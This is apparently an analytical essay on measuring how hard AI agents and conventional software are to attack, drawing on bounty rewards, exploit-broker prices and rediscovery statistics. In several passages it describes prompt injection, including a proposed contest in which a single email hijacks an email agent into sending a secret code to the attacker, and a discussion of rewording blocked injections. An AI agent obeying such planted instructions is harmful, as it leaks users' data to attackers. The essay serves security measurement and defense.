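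In other ways, hijacking an agent is easier than jailbreaking a model. A jailbreak filter can look for a forbidden subject, such as how to make a nerve agent. But a hijacked shopping agent takes an action that is often legitimate, like sending a delivery address to a seller, so the action doesn't look suspicious by itself. The attacker also needs only one harmful action, while a universal jailbreak has to unlock five, eight or ten questions. A company can ban an account that keeps triggering its classifiers, but an injection runs in the victim's account.

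A $50,000 prize for jailbreaking a model could therefore go unclaimed for months even though the same model follows a hidden instruction that took someone an afternoon to write. An agent could also be easy for its own user to jailbreak but hard to attack through hidden instructions, if it requires confirmation before it sends anything.

Some contests that mention injection have the same problem. In March 2026, Stormrae (2026), a company that runs public tests of AI, announced the results of a challenge to trick an agent out of money in its own cryptocurrency wallet. The 14,959 participants sent 64,526 messages, and five participants succeeded, winning over $28,000 in total. But they talked to the agent directly, so the result is mostly about persuasion by a user. Entrants in Vercel's challenge could already run any code inside the sandbox, so it tests how much damage a hijacked agent could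 do rather than how hard the agent is to hijack.

The hacking contest Pwn2Own comes closer. In May 2026, it included coding agents for the first time, and the attack had to arrive through something the contestant controlled, such as a web page, a code repository or a media file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) quotes the organiser's rule that the attack must also involve a common use of the agent. A contestant could still win with an ordinary coding error that doesn't involve the model following instructions in text it reads. Failures are also hard to interpret, because an exploit that misses the time limit might have worked an hour later. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) reports that one contestant couldn't get an exploit of OpenAI's Codex working in the time allowed.

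### A prize that would measure the cost of injection

Suppose an independent organiser sets up an email agent and puts a random 20-digit code in its inbox. Each entrant may send the agent one email and nothing else. The organiser then gives the agent 100 ordinary tasks, such as summarising the morning's messages, starting from a fresh copy each time. The attack works if the code reaches the entrant's server. Nobody has to judge how severe the flaw is, so an entrant with a working attack can be almost certain of being paid. The organiser should publish each attack's success rate, rather than follow OpenAI's safety bounty in rejecting attacks that work less than 50% of the time.

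Immediate feedback would distort less here than in Anthropic's demo, because a real attacker can also tell whether an injection worked by whether the data arrives, and he can practise on his own copy of the agent.

Security researcher James Pavur ran a simpler contest of this kind in October 2026, with no AI agent involved. He put a key that was supposed to unlock some Bitcoin on a server with a known flaw and invited people to steal it. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reports that someone broke in after about 19 hours. But Pavur had put the wrong key on the server, so he had to check his logs and send the prize himself. The 19 hours also greatly overstates the time needed for the attack, because he added a page the attack could use about three hours before the win, according to Cybernews' *Researcher hacks into “Steal My Bitcoin”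 server in PHP security test* (2026). To catch such mistakes, an organiser should test the whole setup with a deliberately weak agent before the contest opens.

The reward should start low and rise on a fixed schedule until someone claims it, as Schechter proposed for software. Pavur's prize rose from about $500 to $2,021, but only because people donated. Stormrae's prize pool grew because 70% of what participants spent on credits went into it. Both prizes therefore depended on how popular the contest was. If a reward rises by $500 a day and somebody claims it at $6,000, that amount at least partly reflects what people were willing to work for, though entrants could still agree to wait for a larger reward.

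All entrants, including those who fail, should also log their hours. Anthropic made a reasonable start in its first test by estimating hours from usage logs and checking the estimates against surveys. It paid $50 for each survey response, regardless of the hours reported.

Finally, the organiser should repeat the contest for every new version of the model and include the previous version each time. Suppose someone breaks the old model at $6,000 in the first round. In the second round, someone breaks the old model at $3,000 and the new one at $9,000. For the same attackers, the new model costs three times as much to break. Comparing $9,000 with the first-round $6,000 would put the increase at only 50%, because it ignores the improvement in attackers that halved the old model's price. If entrants also logged 300 hours on the old model and 900 on the new one, their hours would give a separate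 measurement of the same ratio.

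## What brokers offer and pay for zero-day exploits

Brokers buy exploits to resell to people who will use them, so their prices should be closer than bounties to what an attacker would pay. But many of the best-known figures are offers that nobody may have accepted. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an online compilation of about 150 prices, ranks them by the strength of their evidence. Sales in court records rank highest, followed by leaked invoices and contracts, then government disclosures and press reports with named sources. Brokers' price lists rank well below these, and listings on criminal forums rank lower still, because a seller can ask any price.

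Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 0‑day exploit for iOS* (2026) describes a forum listing from April 2026. The seller claimed to have an exploit chain that took over recent iPhones and worked 95% of the time, and asked $17,000 for exclusive rights. The broker Crowdfense had been offering at least $5 million for iPhone exploits since 2024, almost 300 times as much. Perhaps the exploit didn't work as described, or the seller knew no broker who would trust him. Either way, the $17,000 is poor evidence of what it costs to break into an iPhone.

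### Published offers

Brokers used to keep their price lists private, according to Fortune (2016). That changed in 2015, when Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, announced a program for phone exploits in 2019 and one with much higher rewards in 2024. SC Media lists the 2024 offers by type of phone. The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its own offers in September 2023, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

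| Date | Broker | Target | Offer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1 million, later cut to $500,000 | Fortune |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone | $1.5 million | *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android, full chain | Up to $3 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2023 | Zerodium | Its highest public offer | Up to $2.5 million | SecurityWeek |
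| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Some mobile phone exploits | $200,000 to $20 million | Zero Day |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | SC Media |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android | Up to $5 million | SC Media |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Full chain that arrives by text message and needs no click | Up to $9 million | SecurityWeek |

TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed public price lists in early 2026 and still used the prices from Crowdfense's 2024 program, so those were probably the broker's latest public figures.

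In late 2023, brokers' top offers for a full exploit chain against a phone were $2.5 million, $3 million and $20 million. The phone was equally hard to attack whichever broker made the offer. Part of the gap may have come from outdated price lists. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than they advertised and hadn't updated their figures, according to SecurityWeek. He had a stake in the comparison, but Crowdfense raised its offers the next year, which fits what he said.

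Published prices can also be too high. Ablon interviewed people in the trade for a RAND study of 207 exploits. She heard that, to influence the market, developers and brokers commonly exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them. But one firm told her its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list. An outsider therefore can't correct a published price by subtracting a standard percentage.

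The advertised prices also apply only to the most complete attacks. In 2024, Crowdfense offered $10,000 to $9 million for full chains or exclusive capabilities that nobody had reported, according to terms quoted by Security Affairs. It said it would judge partial chains case by case and pay for them in proportion. A researcher who could break into a phone's browser but not out of its sandbox couldn't expect the price of a full chain.

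### Recorded sales

Recorded sale prices are mostly much lower than the offers. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists the three Flash exploits that Vitaliy Toropov sold to Hacking Team between 2013 and 2015 for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000, all without exclusivity. Hacking Team paid $95,000 for exclusive rights to a Windows exploit after the seller asked for $150,000, and $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000. These sales are consistent with what Ablon heard in interviews, which was that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000 to $100,000, some sold for up to $300,000, and even the rare full iPhone exploit chains seldom reached $1 million. Ablon's figures date from 2017, so current prices may be a good deal higher.

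Even a recorded sale shows only one of the prices an exploit might have sold for. The same compilation lists three prices for a single Linux flaw that the security researcher Charlie Miller was selling in 2007. He declined $10,000 from one US agency. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, then paid $50,000 without that condition. The highest offer was eight times the lowest, although the research behind the exploit was the same.

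Urgency can raise a price too. In 2016, the FBI paid $900,000 for a way past the passcode of one iPhone that had belonged to a terrorist in San Bernardino, according to press reports in the compilation. Ablon thought high demand to unlock that phone had probably driven up the price.

Brokers' commissions explain little of the difference between offers and sales. The compilation gives commissions of 15% to 17% for two brokers. One, known as the grugq, arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit for $250,000 in 2012 and took 15%, which left the developer with $212,500. A broker that buys exploits and resells them under its own name may keep far more, but its accounts are private.

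### What Operation Zero paid Peter Williams

The best-documented recent sales are those of Peter Williams, discussed earlier. He was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the defence contractor L3Harris that sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight items from the company and sold them to Operation Zero.

Reports differ on how much Peter Williams made because some give what the broker promised and others what it paid. iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia* says he sold the exploits for $4 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, from October 2025, refers only to "the promise of millions of dollars". In the formal charges, *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), the department seeks forfeiture of $1.3 million. That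 sum alone doesn't establish what the broker paid, because it covers property he used in the crime as well as property he gained from it.

When the Trenchant executive was sentenced in February 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia clarified that his contracts were worth up to $4 million and that he had received $1.3 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* notes that the court papers describe upfront payments "in excess of" $1.3 million, so the true figure may be higher. For the eight items he sold, that averages $162,500 each received, out of a promised maximum of $500,000 each.

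Neither average is very informative, because the contracts differed so much. The terms below come from the two Zero Day articles.

| Item | Contract | Promised | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2022 | About $240,000 | Extra payments once the buyer had confirmed that it worked, and for updates |
| 2 | December 2023 | $2 million | In line with a public offer by Operation Zero |
| 8 | June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 at the start, then two payments of $100,000 |

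The three contracts account for $2.74 million of the $4 million, which leaves an average of about $250,000 for each of the other five items. Williams received the first $300,000 for Item 8 before the FBI confronted him with its evidence. If he received about $1.3 million altogether, about $1 million of that was for the other seven items, so Operation Zero can't have paid the full $2 million for Item 2.

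The risk of a patch probably explains little of the shortfall. In the RAND data, outsiders discovered exploits at a steady rate of about 14.5% a year, which gives an exploit a 3.6% chance of being discovered within three months. Even if both $100,000 payments for Item 8 were due after three months, the seller's expected loss would be only about $7,000. Updates that break an exploit by accident would add to this. The $4 million also included money for future support, at $10,000 a month in one contract, and Williams could no longer earn the rest once the FBI caught him.

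The court papers don't identify the items he sold, so it is unclear whether they were full chains. The Justice Department calls them "cyber-exploit components". Zero Day reports that Trenchant sold its products both as multi-component tools and as separate components, so some of the eight items may have been nearly complete chains. *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* suggests that they attacked phones or browsers, because prosecutors said the tools could reach millions of devices.

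*Confirmed Historical Prices* unfairly compares the $162,500 average with Operation Zero's $20 million offer to argue that brokers pay much less than they advertise. The $20 million was the most the broker would pay for any phone exploit, while the $162,500 is an average over unidentified components that the broker hadn't finished paying for. The only contract that anyone has matched to a public offer is the one for Item 2, and prosecutors considered its $2 million price consistent with that offer. Many other prices would have been consistent with it too, since Operation Zero's range that autumn ran from $200,000 to $20 million.

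The payments are even weaker evidence of what the exploits cost to make, because Williams had almost no production costs to cover. He copied the exploits onto a portable drive, though he may have written some of the code himself in his job. He told the FBI that Items 1 and 3 alone were worth about $35 million to Trenchant, yet he had agreed to sell Item 1 for about $240,000. Trenchant had to pay its researchers and could sell its tools to several governments at full price.

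### What later users pay

Operation Zero was in effect a second user of tools that Trenchant had developed for other customers, and it bought at least one of them for a small fraction of what the owner stood to lose. Other users may have paid even less. US officials say the broker resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to Zero Day. Williams also discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, which suggests that copies were spreading.

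Nobody has published the price of those copies, but a late copy should be cheap because making one costs almost nothing. The forum seller with the $17,000 iPhone exploit asked $900 to $3,000 from buyers who didn't need exclusivity. He would have needed six to 19 of them to match the exclusive price. His exploit may have been worthless, but the discount makes sense because these buyers gave up control over who else had the attack.

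A high price for the first buyer doesn't protect a phone's owner for long if the exploit leaks. A criminal who gets it later pays for a copy, delivery and perhaps updates, but doesn't have to cover the millions that somebody spent finding the flaws.

### Why phone prices rose

In 2012, Forbes put the price of an iPhone exploit at between $100,000 and $250,000. In 2024, Crowdfense offered at least 20 times the top of that range. The increase is probably because Apple and Google made phones harder to break into, so a working attack now takes more exploits and more skilled labour.

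Some evidence supports this. Ablon found that buyers generally paid more when flaws were hard to find or when few people had found any in the product. She also notes that a developer may need extra exploits to get around a product's protections, which adds research time. TrendAI reports that Crowdfense's prices are much lower for edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet, than for its other targets. A way through a firewall can be very valuable to a spy, so the low prices may well mean that firewalls are easier to break, though they could also mean that spies would rather break into phones.

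The RAND study also estimated what labour an exploit takes. It assumed a salary of $150,000, added 40% for the employer's other costs, and counted a month to find the flaw and 22 days, the median in its data, to build the exploit. In working days, this comes to

$$\frac{\$150{,}000 \times 1.4}{261} \times (21.45 + 15.73) \approx \$29{,}915$$

This leaves out equipment and, more importantly, failed searches. Another research team told RAND that each of its researchers shipped about four working exploits a year. At the same salary, that is $52,500 per exploit, including time spent on dead ends. Both estimates are of the same order as the $39,000 to $95,000 that Hacking Team paid in those years, so the price of an ordinary software exploit may have been close to its labour cost.

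Prices and labour costs look much further apart for phones. Crowdfense's $5 million would pay for about 24 years of one researcher's work at RAND's rate. A team of eight might conceivably need three years to build a full iPhone chain, and the offer would then roughly match the labour cost. But if the same team needed six months, labour would cost $840,000, and something else would have to account for most of the price. No broker or developer has published how many hours a chain takes to build.

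RAND's data can't settle the question. Of the 127 exploits in its analysis of lifetimes, 81 are for Windows or Linux, and the platforms it names don't include phones. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the sample small and potentially idiosyncratic. The study also has no records of how long each search for a vulnerability took, and better-written software would probably lengthen that stage most.

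One case in the study seems to count against the idea that every new defence raises costs. Software makers concentrated on protecting one area of a program's memory, the stack, because attackers were exploiting it most. Exploit developers moved to another area, the heap, which was harder to attack in principle but had fewer protections. The time they took to develop an exploit didn't change, so at least in that group, the defences seem to have changed only where people attacked.

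Some defences could even lower the price of an exploit, because a buyer pays for the time it will keep working. The exploits RAND studied lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider discovered and disclosed the flaw, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months. If a buyer gains $50,000 a month from an exploit that lasts the average time, it is worth about $4.1 million. If the phone's maker gets better at catching attacks and the average life falls to a year, the same exploit is worth $600,000, so a broker would offer less for it even though the phone's owner is safer.

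Growing demand can raise exploit prices even if phones get no harder to hack. Spyware companies sell the same capability to many governments, so as more governments buy, brokers can offer developers more for an exploit. According to *Confirmed Historical Prices*, a leaked 2016 price list shows the Israeli company NSO Group charging $500,000 to install its spyware and $650,000 to watch ten phones. Five customers at those rates would bring in $5.75 million, enough to pay for a $5 million exploit, though not for the company's other costs. Mexico's government says it spent $61 million on NSO's spyware between 2011 and 2018.

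The supply of skilled people may matter as much. Four people developed 110 of the 204 exploits that RAND's charts credit to particular researchers. If output depends on so few people, a rival employer can raise prices quickly by hiring two of them, even if the software stays the same.

Legal risk probably contributes too, above all at Operation Zero. Prosecutors say Williams chose the Russian broker simply because it paid the most. He earned more than $775,000 at Trenchant in 2024. At that rate, his 87 months in prison would cost him about $5.6 million in salary, over four times what the broker had paid him. The US Treasury sanctioned Zelenyuk and his company the day Williams was sentenced. A careful seller would now want a very large premium to deal with them, or would refuse altogether.

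Zerodium's early offers are hard to explain by defences alone. It offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015, halved that within a year, and was offering $1.5 million by September 2016. The difficulty of attacking an iPhone can't have halved and then tripled in that time, although Apple may have improved its defences in 2016. The $1 million offer was a temporary promotion, so marketing explains part of the change. Better defences are probably one reason offers have risen since 2012, but the offers don't show how much of the rise is due to them.

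### Would a broker buy a prompt injection?

Public price lists are a poor way to find out whether brokers buy prompt injections. The offers above are for phones, browsers and messaging apps, and Crowdfense's 2024 program added enterprise software and wireless components. An AI agent might count as enterprise software. A broker could also buy an injection privately, as the first part of a longer exploit chain. Ablon reports that customers often can't tell even their suppliers which product they want to attack, so they are unlikely to advertise an interest in a particular company's email agent.

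One reason to expect a thin market for injections is that the company that runs an agent can change the model or its filters for all users at once, without waiting for them to install an update. If an injection is worth $50,000 a month to a spy agency but lasts only a month, the agency shouldn't pay more than $50,000 for it. But brokers already have ways to deal with short-lived goods. Williams agreed to provide support by the month, and the US firm Endgame once sold a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million. A broker could sell a subscription to working injections and write a new one whenever the old one failed. Rapid repairs would lower the price of any one injection, but they wouldn't rule out a market.

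Injections also work only some of the time. A government that wants to get into one minister's inbox may get very few tries. If an injection works on 40% of attempts and each attempt is independent, three emails succeed 78% of the time, but they may leave up to three strange messages in the inbox. A phone exploit that works 95% of the time is much safer to use. Still, the buyer could measure an injection's success rate on its own copy of the agent before paying. Someone who sends emails by the million would hardly care about the failures, so unreliability explains a lack of interest from spy agencies better than a lack of interest from criminals.

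Exclusivity looks like a bigger obstacle. A prompt injection is text, so a buyer who reads it during testing can refuse to pay and then reword it, and the seller would struggle to prove the copying. Everyone who receives the attack also gets a readable copy, including the agent's maker, whose servers process it. Conventional exploits leak too, as Williams found when his code turned up in South Korea, but recovering and adapting one usually takes an expert. The difficulty of keeping an injection exclusive would lower its price even if the trick had taken a year to find.

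Finally, buyers and researchers both have alternatives to the exploit market. A buyer can often get the same emails with a stolen password or by hiring a firm like i-Soon. A researcher can report the injection and stay within the law. Meta paid $90,000 for the fake tool messages in Muse, which would have been near the top of the usual range for exploits on the government market in 2017. A broker would have to offer enough above that to make up for the legal risk and the loss of public credit.

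But this can't apply to every agent. Anthropic paid only $100 for the injection that stole keys from its code-review tool, and a broker could easily have outbid that. If legal bounties keep the market small, brokers should be most active where bounties are low and the agent has access to something valuable, such as a company's source code. Evidence of private sales of exploits for coding agents but not for Muse would support that explanation. If rapid repair were the main cause, sales should be more common for agents that customers install themselves and rarely update.

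### What a missing price can mean

A sale needs a specialist who can produce the attack for less than the buyer would pay. The most a sensible buyer would pay is the value of the attack or the cost of the cheapest alternative, whichever is lower. If $c$ is the specialist's cost, including the broker's commission and legal risk, $v$ the value to the buyer and $s$ the cost of the cheapest alternative, a sale is possible only if

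$$c < \min(v, s)$$

The figures in the table are invented.

| Agent | Specialist's cost | Cheapest alternative | Value to the buyer | Sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hijack | $500 | $500, by writing an injection himself | $50,000 | No |
| Hard to hijack, little to steal | $400,000 | $600,000 | $50,000 | No |
| Hard to hijack, but a password opens the same inbox | $400,000 | $20,000 | $1 million | No |
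| Moderately hard to hijack | $30,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes, for between $30,000 and $150,000 |

Injections against the easiest agent to attack and the two hardest have no market price. The price of an injection against the moderately hard agent might not be public, because the broker and the buyer both have reasons to keep it secret. An outsider who finds no price for an injection therefore can't tell which row the agent belongs in.

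A newly advertised price would be nearly as ambiguous. Suppose a broker announces next year that it will pay up to $150,000 for injections against a popular email agent. The agent's developer may have improved its defences so much that the broker's customers can no longer write their own attacks and have to hire specialists. The agent could instead have become easier to attack, so that specialists can now produce an injection for less than it is worth. Or the developer may have connected the agent to its users' bank accounts, which would make an injection more valuable.

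## Statistical studies of rewards and bug discovery

A single payout may reflect luck, but luck should largely average out over hundreds of payouts, and several studies have data on that scale. These studies generally lack the most useful number, the hours that finders worked, so they rely on indirect signs of difficulty, such as how reports change when a reward rises or how often two people find the same flaw.

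### Chrome and Firefox

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared about three years of rewards for flaws in two web browsers. The averages in the table are calculated from the totals.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $580,000 | $570,000 |
| Bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average bounty | About $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws that came from the program | 28% | 24% |

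Mozilla paid 2.6 times as much per flaw as Google did, but the higher price did not mean that Firefox was harder to break. Finifter and colleagues found far more critical flaws in Firefox than in Chrome, and attributed this to a difference in how the two browsers are built. The average payments differ because Mozilla paid a fixed sum, while Google usually paid little but offered a chance of much more. Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers* reports that Google's program was the more popular of the two, possibly because the chance of a large payment attracted people.

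The study, as quoted in Network Computing, estimated that a browser security developer cost around $500 a day. At that rate, Chrome's average bounty would have paid for 2.3 days of work, though finders may have spent far more or less time. Most people who received a reward received only one, so few of them could have been living on bounties.

Google sometimes raised rewards within a single product because flaws had become harder to find. When it increased Chrome's top reward to $3,133.70, it said the browser's sandbox had made the most severe bugs harder to find, according to BGR. In August 2012, after outside reports had dropped significantly, it added bonuses of $1,000 or more for particularly exploitable flaws. Google took the drop as a signal that bugs were becoming harder to find (Chromium Blog, 2012), though reports also drop when fewer people are looking.

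### Falling returns and the pull of new programs

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined the dates and amounts of rewards in 35 public HackerOne programs. Discoveries typically peaked within weeks of a program's launch and then declined roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch. By that formula, a program gets about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first.

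They also estimated what one researcher can expect from staying with one program. Total earnings after $k$ flaws grow as $k^{1.40}$, so later flaws pay more than earlier ones. However, the share of researchers who get as far as $k$ flaws falls as $k^{-1.85}$. Multiplying the two gives the expected payoff:

$$k^{1.40} \times k^{-1.85} = k^{-0.45}$$

By the tenth flaw, this payoff is about 35% of what it was at the first. Across all programs, the same calculation gives a payoff that rises slowly, as $k^{0.19}$, so researchers do better by moving on to other programs. Rewards therefore seem to rise as the remaining flaws get harder, but too slowly to make up for the extra difficulty. One weakness of the estimate is that the data don't show why researchers stop. A researcher who stops after three flaws may have found the fourth too hard, or may have left for a better offer.

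Many researchers probably did leave older programs for new ones. In the simplest of four regressions, each new program that opened in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports at every existing program. If five opened in one month, an older program would be expected to receive about six fewer reports, even if its software was no harder to attack than before. Programs with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries.

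New bounty programs should draw researchers away from older ones just as much when the targets are AI agents, because the effect depends on researchers' choices rather than on the type of flaw. When Meta opened its Muse bounty to everyone, some people may have stopped testing other companies' agents. It is less certain that discoveries within a program would decline in the same way. Part of that decline presumably happens because the easy flaws get fixed, and if rewording a blocked prompt injection makes it work again, the tenth injection may be as easy to find as the first. But Maillart and colleagues also think that each researcher has a particular set of skills and eventually runs out of ideas, which could happen with injections too.

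The sample covers only programs that published their rewards, which excludes another 45 public programs. Incomplete coverage affects all research on HackerOne's public data. Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, collected about 125,000 vulnerabilities from the platform, but public listings make up only around 20% of those HackerOne handles.

### What a higher reward brings in

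Economists measure the response to a price by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price. At a constant elasticity of 0.2, doubling a reward multiplies the number of reports by

$$2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$$

A program that pays for 100 reports a month at $5,000 each would get about 115 if it paid $10,000 each. Its monthly bill would rise from $500,000 to $1.15 million, so each of the 15 extra reports would effectively cost more than $43,000.

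In *Hacking for Good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) used HackerOne data to estimate the elasticity of bug reports with respect to bounty size. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) describes their median estimate as low, and concludes that reputation, rather than the bounty, is the part of a researcher's compensation that matters. Other evidence supports this conclusion. In a 2019 HackerOne survey that Wachs cites, about 40% of researchers said they took part to learn and build a career, and only 14% for the money, though the sample wasn't representative. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) counted nearly 160,000 flaws reported through Open Bug Bounty, a platform that pays nothing, though most flaws of this kind do little harm and people can find them with automated tools.

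A low elasticity makes rewards a poor guide to how much work the flaws took to find, because a company that gets nearly the same reports at $5,000 as at $10,000 can offer either amount.

People who find serious flaws may respond more strongly to higher rewards than the average researcher does. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than ten years with little change. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google's own research division, compares the flaws people reported before and after the increase. Its data cover 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers from January 2023 to December 2024.

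| Flaws | Per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, then 48.3 | $1,507, then $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, then 15.3 | $2,292, then $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Reports of exceptional merit | 1.5, then 4.7 | $5,064, then $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Wang and colleagues calculate each elasticity by dividing the total percentage increase in flaws by the total percentage increase in the average reward. For all flaws, that is 37% divided by 177%, or about 0.21. The constant-elasticity formula would give about 0.3 for the same figures, which is still low.

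The response was much stronger for flaws in Google's most important products. These rose from about 1% of all flaws to about 7%, and from roughly one every three months to more than three a month. The estimated elasticity is 7.24, but the interval is wide (2.2 to 32.4) because there were so few of these flaws.

Most of these extra flaws had probably existed already. Wang and colleagues suggest that professional researchers could always have found them and that the new rewards paid for the effort. If so, the scarcity of such reports before July 2024 was weak evidence that Google's top products were secure. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets.

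The evidence that the higher rewards caused the change is moderately good for the most important products and weak for the total. A test for a sudden jump in all flaws in July 2024 estimated an increase of ten per month, but the interval included zero. When Wang and colleagues left out flaws in Google's cloud products, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value flaws remained. They had no data on how many hours anyone worked or on what other companies' programs lost.

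Two Google programs whose posted rewards had stayed about the same served as a comparison. Their average payout still rose by 76%, from $1,783 to $3,142, probably because people reported a different mix of flaws. Someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that Google had raised its rewards or that its software had become harder to attack.

People who attack AI agents for a living probably respond to money in much the same way. OpenAI's 2026 increase could therefore bring in more reports of serious flaws even if its products haven't become easier to break.

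### How often people find the same flaw

Rediscovery, in which a second person independently finds a known flaw, measures difficulty without using price. Suppose someone reports a flaw while 20 other researchers are still searching. If each has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If each has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. A flaw that several people report was therefore probably easy to find.

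In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied bug reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They collected 25,358 valid reports for Chromium from 2008 to 2022 and 6,066 for Firefox from 2012 to 2022. They removed repeat reports by the same person and counted reports of the same flaw by different people as rediscoveries. They compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mostly testers use.

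| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws with at least one rediscovery | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Outside researchers who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days until a patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Atefi and colleagues reasonably conclude that flaws are harder to find in Chromium's stable releases, because testers have already caught many of the easy ones. The rediscovery rate is twice as high in stable releases, but more than six times as many outsiders reported flaws in them, and each flaw stayed open more than six times as long. That much more searching should have raised the rate further if the flaws were equally easy to find.

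Rediscoveries were most common in the first days after a report and then became less frequent. This suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for years. Patching reduces the number of easy flaws only if the patches keep working, so this finding may not apply to prompt injection.

In the same study, people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others. This counts against reading rewards as a measure of difficulty, because both programs pay more for more severe flaws, and people should rediscover harder flaws less often. Higher rewards probably explain part of the result, because they attract more searchers to the same flaws, so rediscovery rates are not entirely independent of price either.

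A rediscovery rate also measures how hard it is to find one particular flaw, while an attacker can use any flaw that works. Suppose a 40-hour search costs $4,000 and has a 0.5% chance of finding a given flaw. Finding that flaw would cost $800,000 on average. But if the software has 200 flaws, each equally hard to find, the same $4,000 search would find one on average.

If AI companies published their duplicate rates for prompt injection reports, a high rate would be good evidence that the reported attacks were easy to find. A low rate could mean either that each attack was hard to find or that there were so many that people rarely found the same one. Suppose 50 researchers each write a working injection in an afternoon, and 20,000 wordings would have worked. If they choose at random, the chance that at least two of them submit the same wording is only about 6%. The company would probably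 see no duplicates, even though each attack took only an afternoon to write.

Two independent teams could help to tell these cases apart. If each finds 40 techniques and 20 of them are the same, a standard estimate of the total is

$$\frac{40 \times 40}{20} = 80$$

If the two teams find only two of the same techniques, the estimate is 800, and blocking the reported ones would make little difference. The method assumes that every technique is equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher.

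A company would have to count techniques rather than wordings, or every rephrasing would look like a new discovery. It should also publish how many people were searching and how quickly it blocked each attack, because an injection that stops working after a day will have few rediscoveries however easy it was to find. The number of searchers can change quickly. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites research showing that an influx of bounty hunters during the COVID-19 pandemic led to more duplicate reports, which reduced what each person could expect to earn.

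### Prices in a criminal market

Bounty data leave out buyers who intend to attack someone. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied such buyers from inside a Russian criminal forum, which he calls RuMarket to protect his anonymity. He spent about six months building a credible identity and gaining admission. He then read the forum's adverts from July 2010 to April 2017 and recorded 89 exploits for 57 publicly known vulnerabilities. Buyers could use these exploits only against people who hadn't installed the patch, because none were zero-days.

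The prices are sellers' asking prices, which are normally poor evidence, but these are more reliable because RuMarket punished cheats and most sellers used its escrow service, which holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. Allodi also excluded sellers whom the forum had banned or identified as cheats. He divided the price of a package equally among the exploits in it.

Exploits sold on their own mostly cost between $150 and $8,000, with a median of around $2,000. Most of Google's rewards for Chrome at the time were $1,000 or less. Because criminals can sell copies of the same exploit, this comparison is weak evidence of what an exploit costs to produce.

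Older exploits tended to be cheaper. In Allodi's simplest model, an exploit twice as old cost about 20% less. Age doesn't change the work that went into building an exploit, so the lower price presumably reflects the shrinking number of people it still worked on. When he let the effect differ by software maker, doubling the age cut the price of exploits for Oracle's Java by about 60% but made little difference for Microsoft and Adobe. The Java result depends on only five exploits, one priced at $5,000 and four at $25. Allodi found no relation between an exploit's price and the severity score of the flaw it used.

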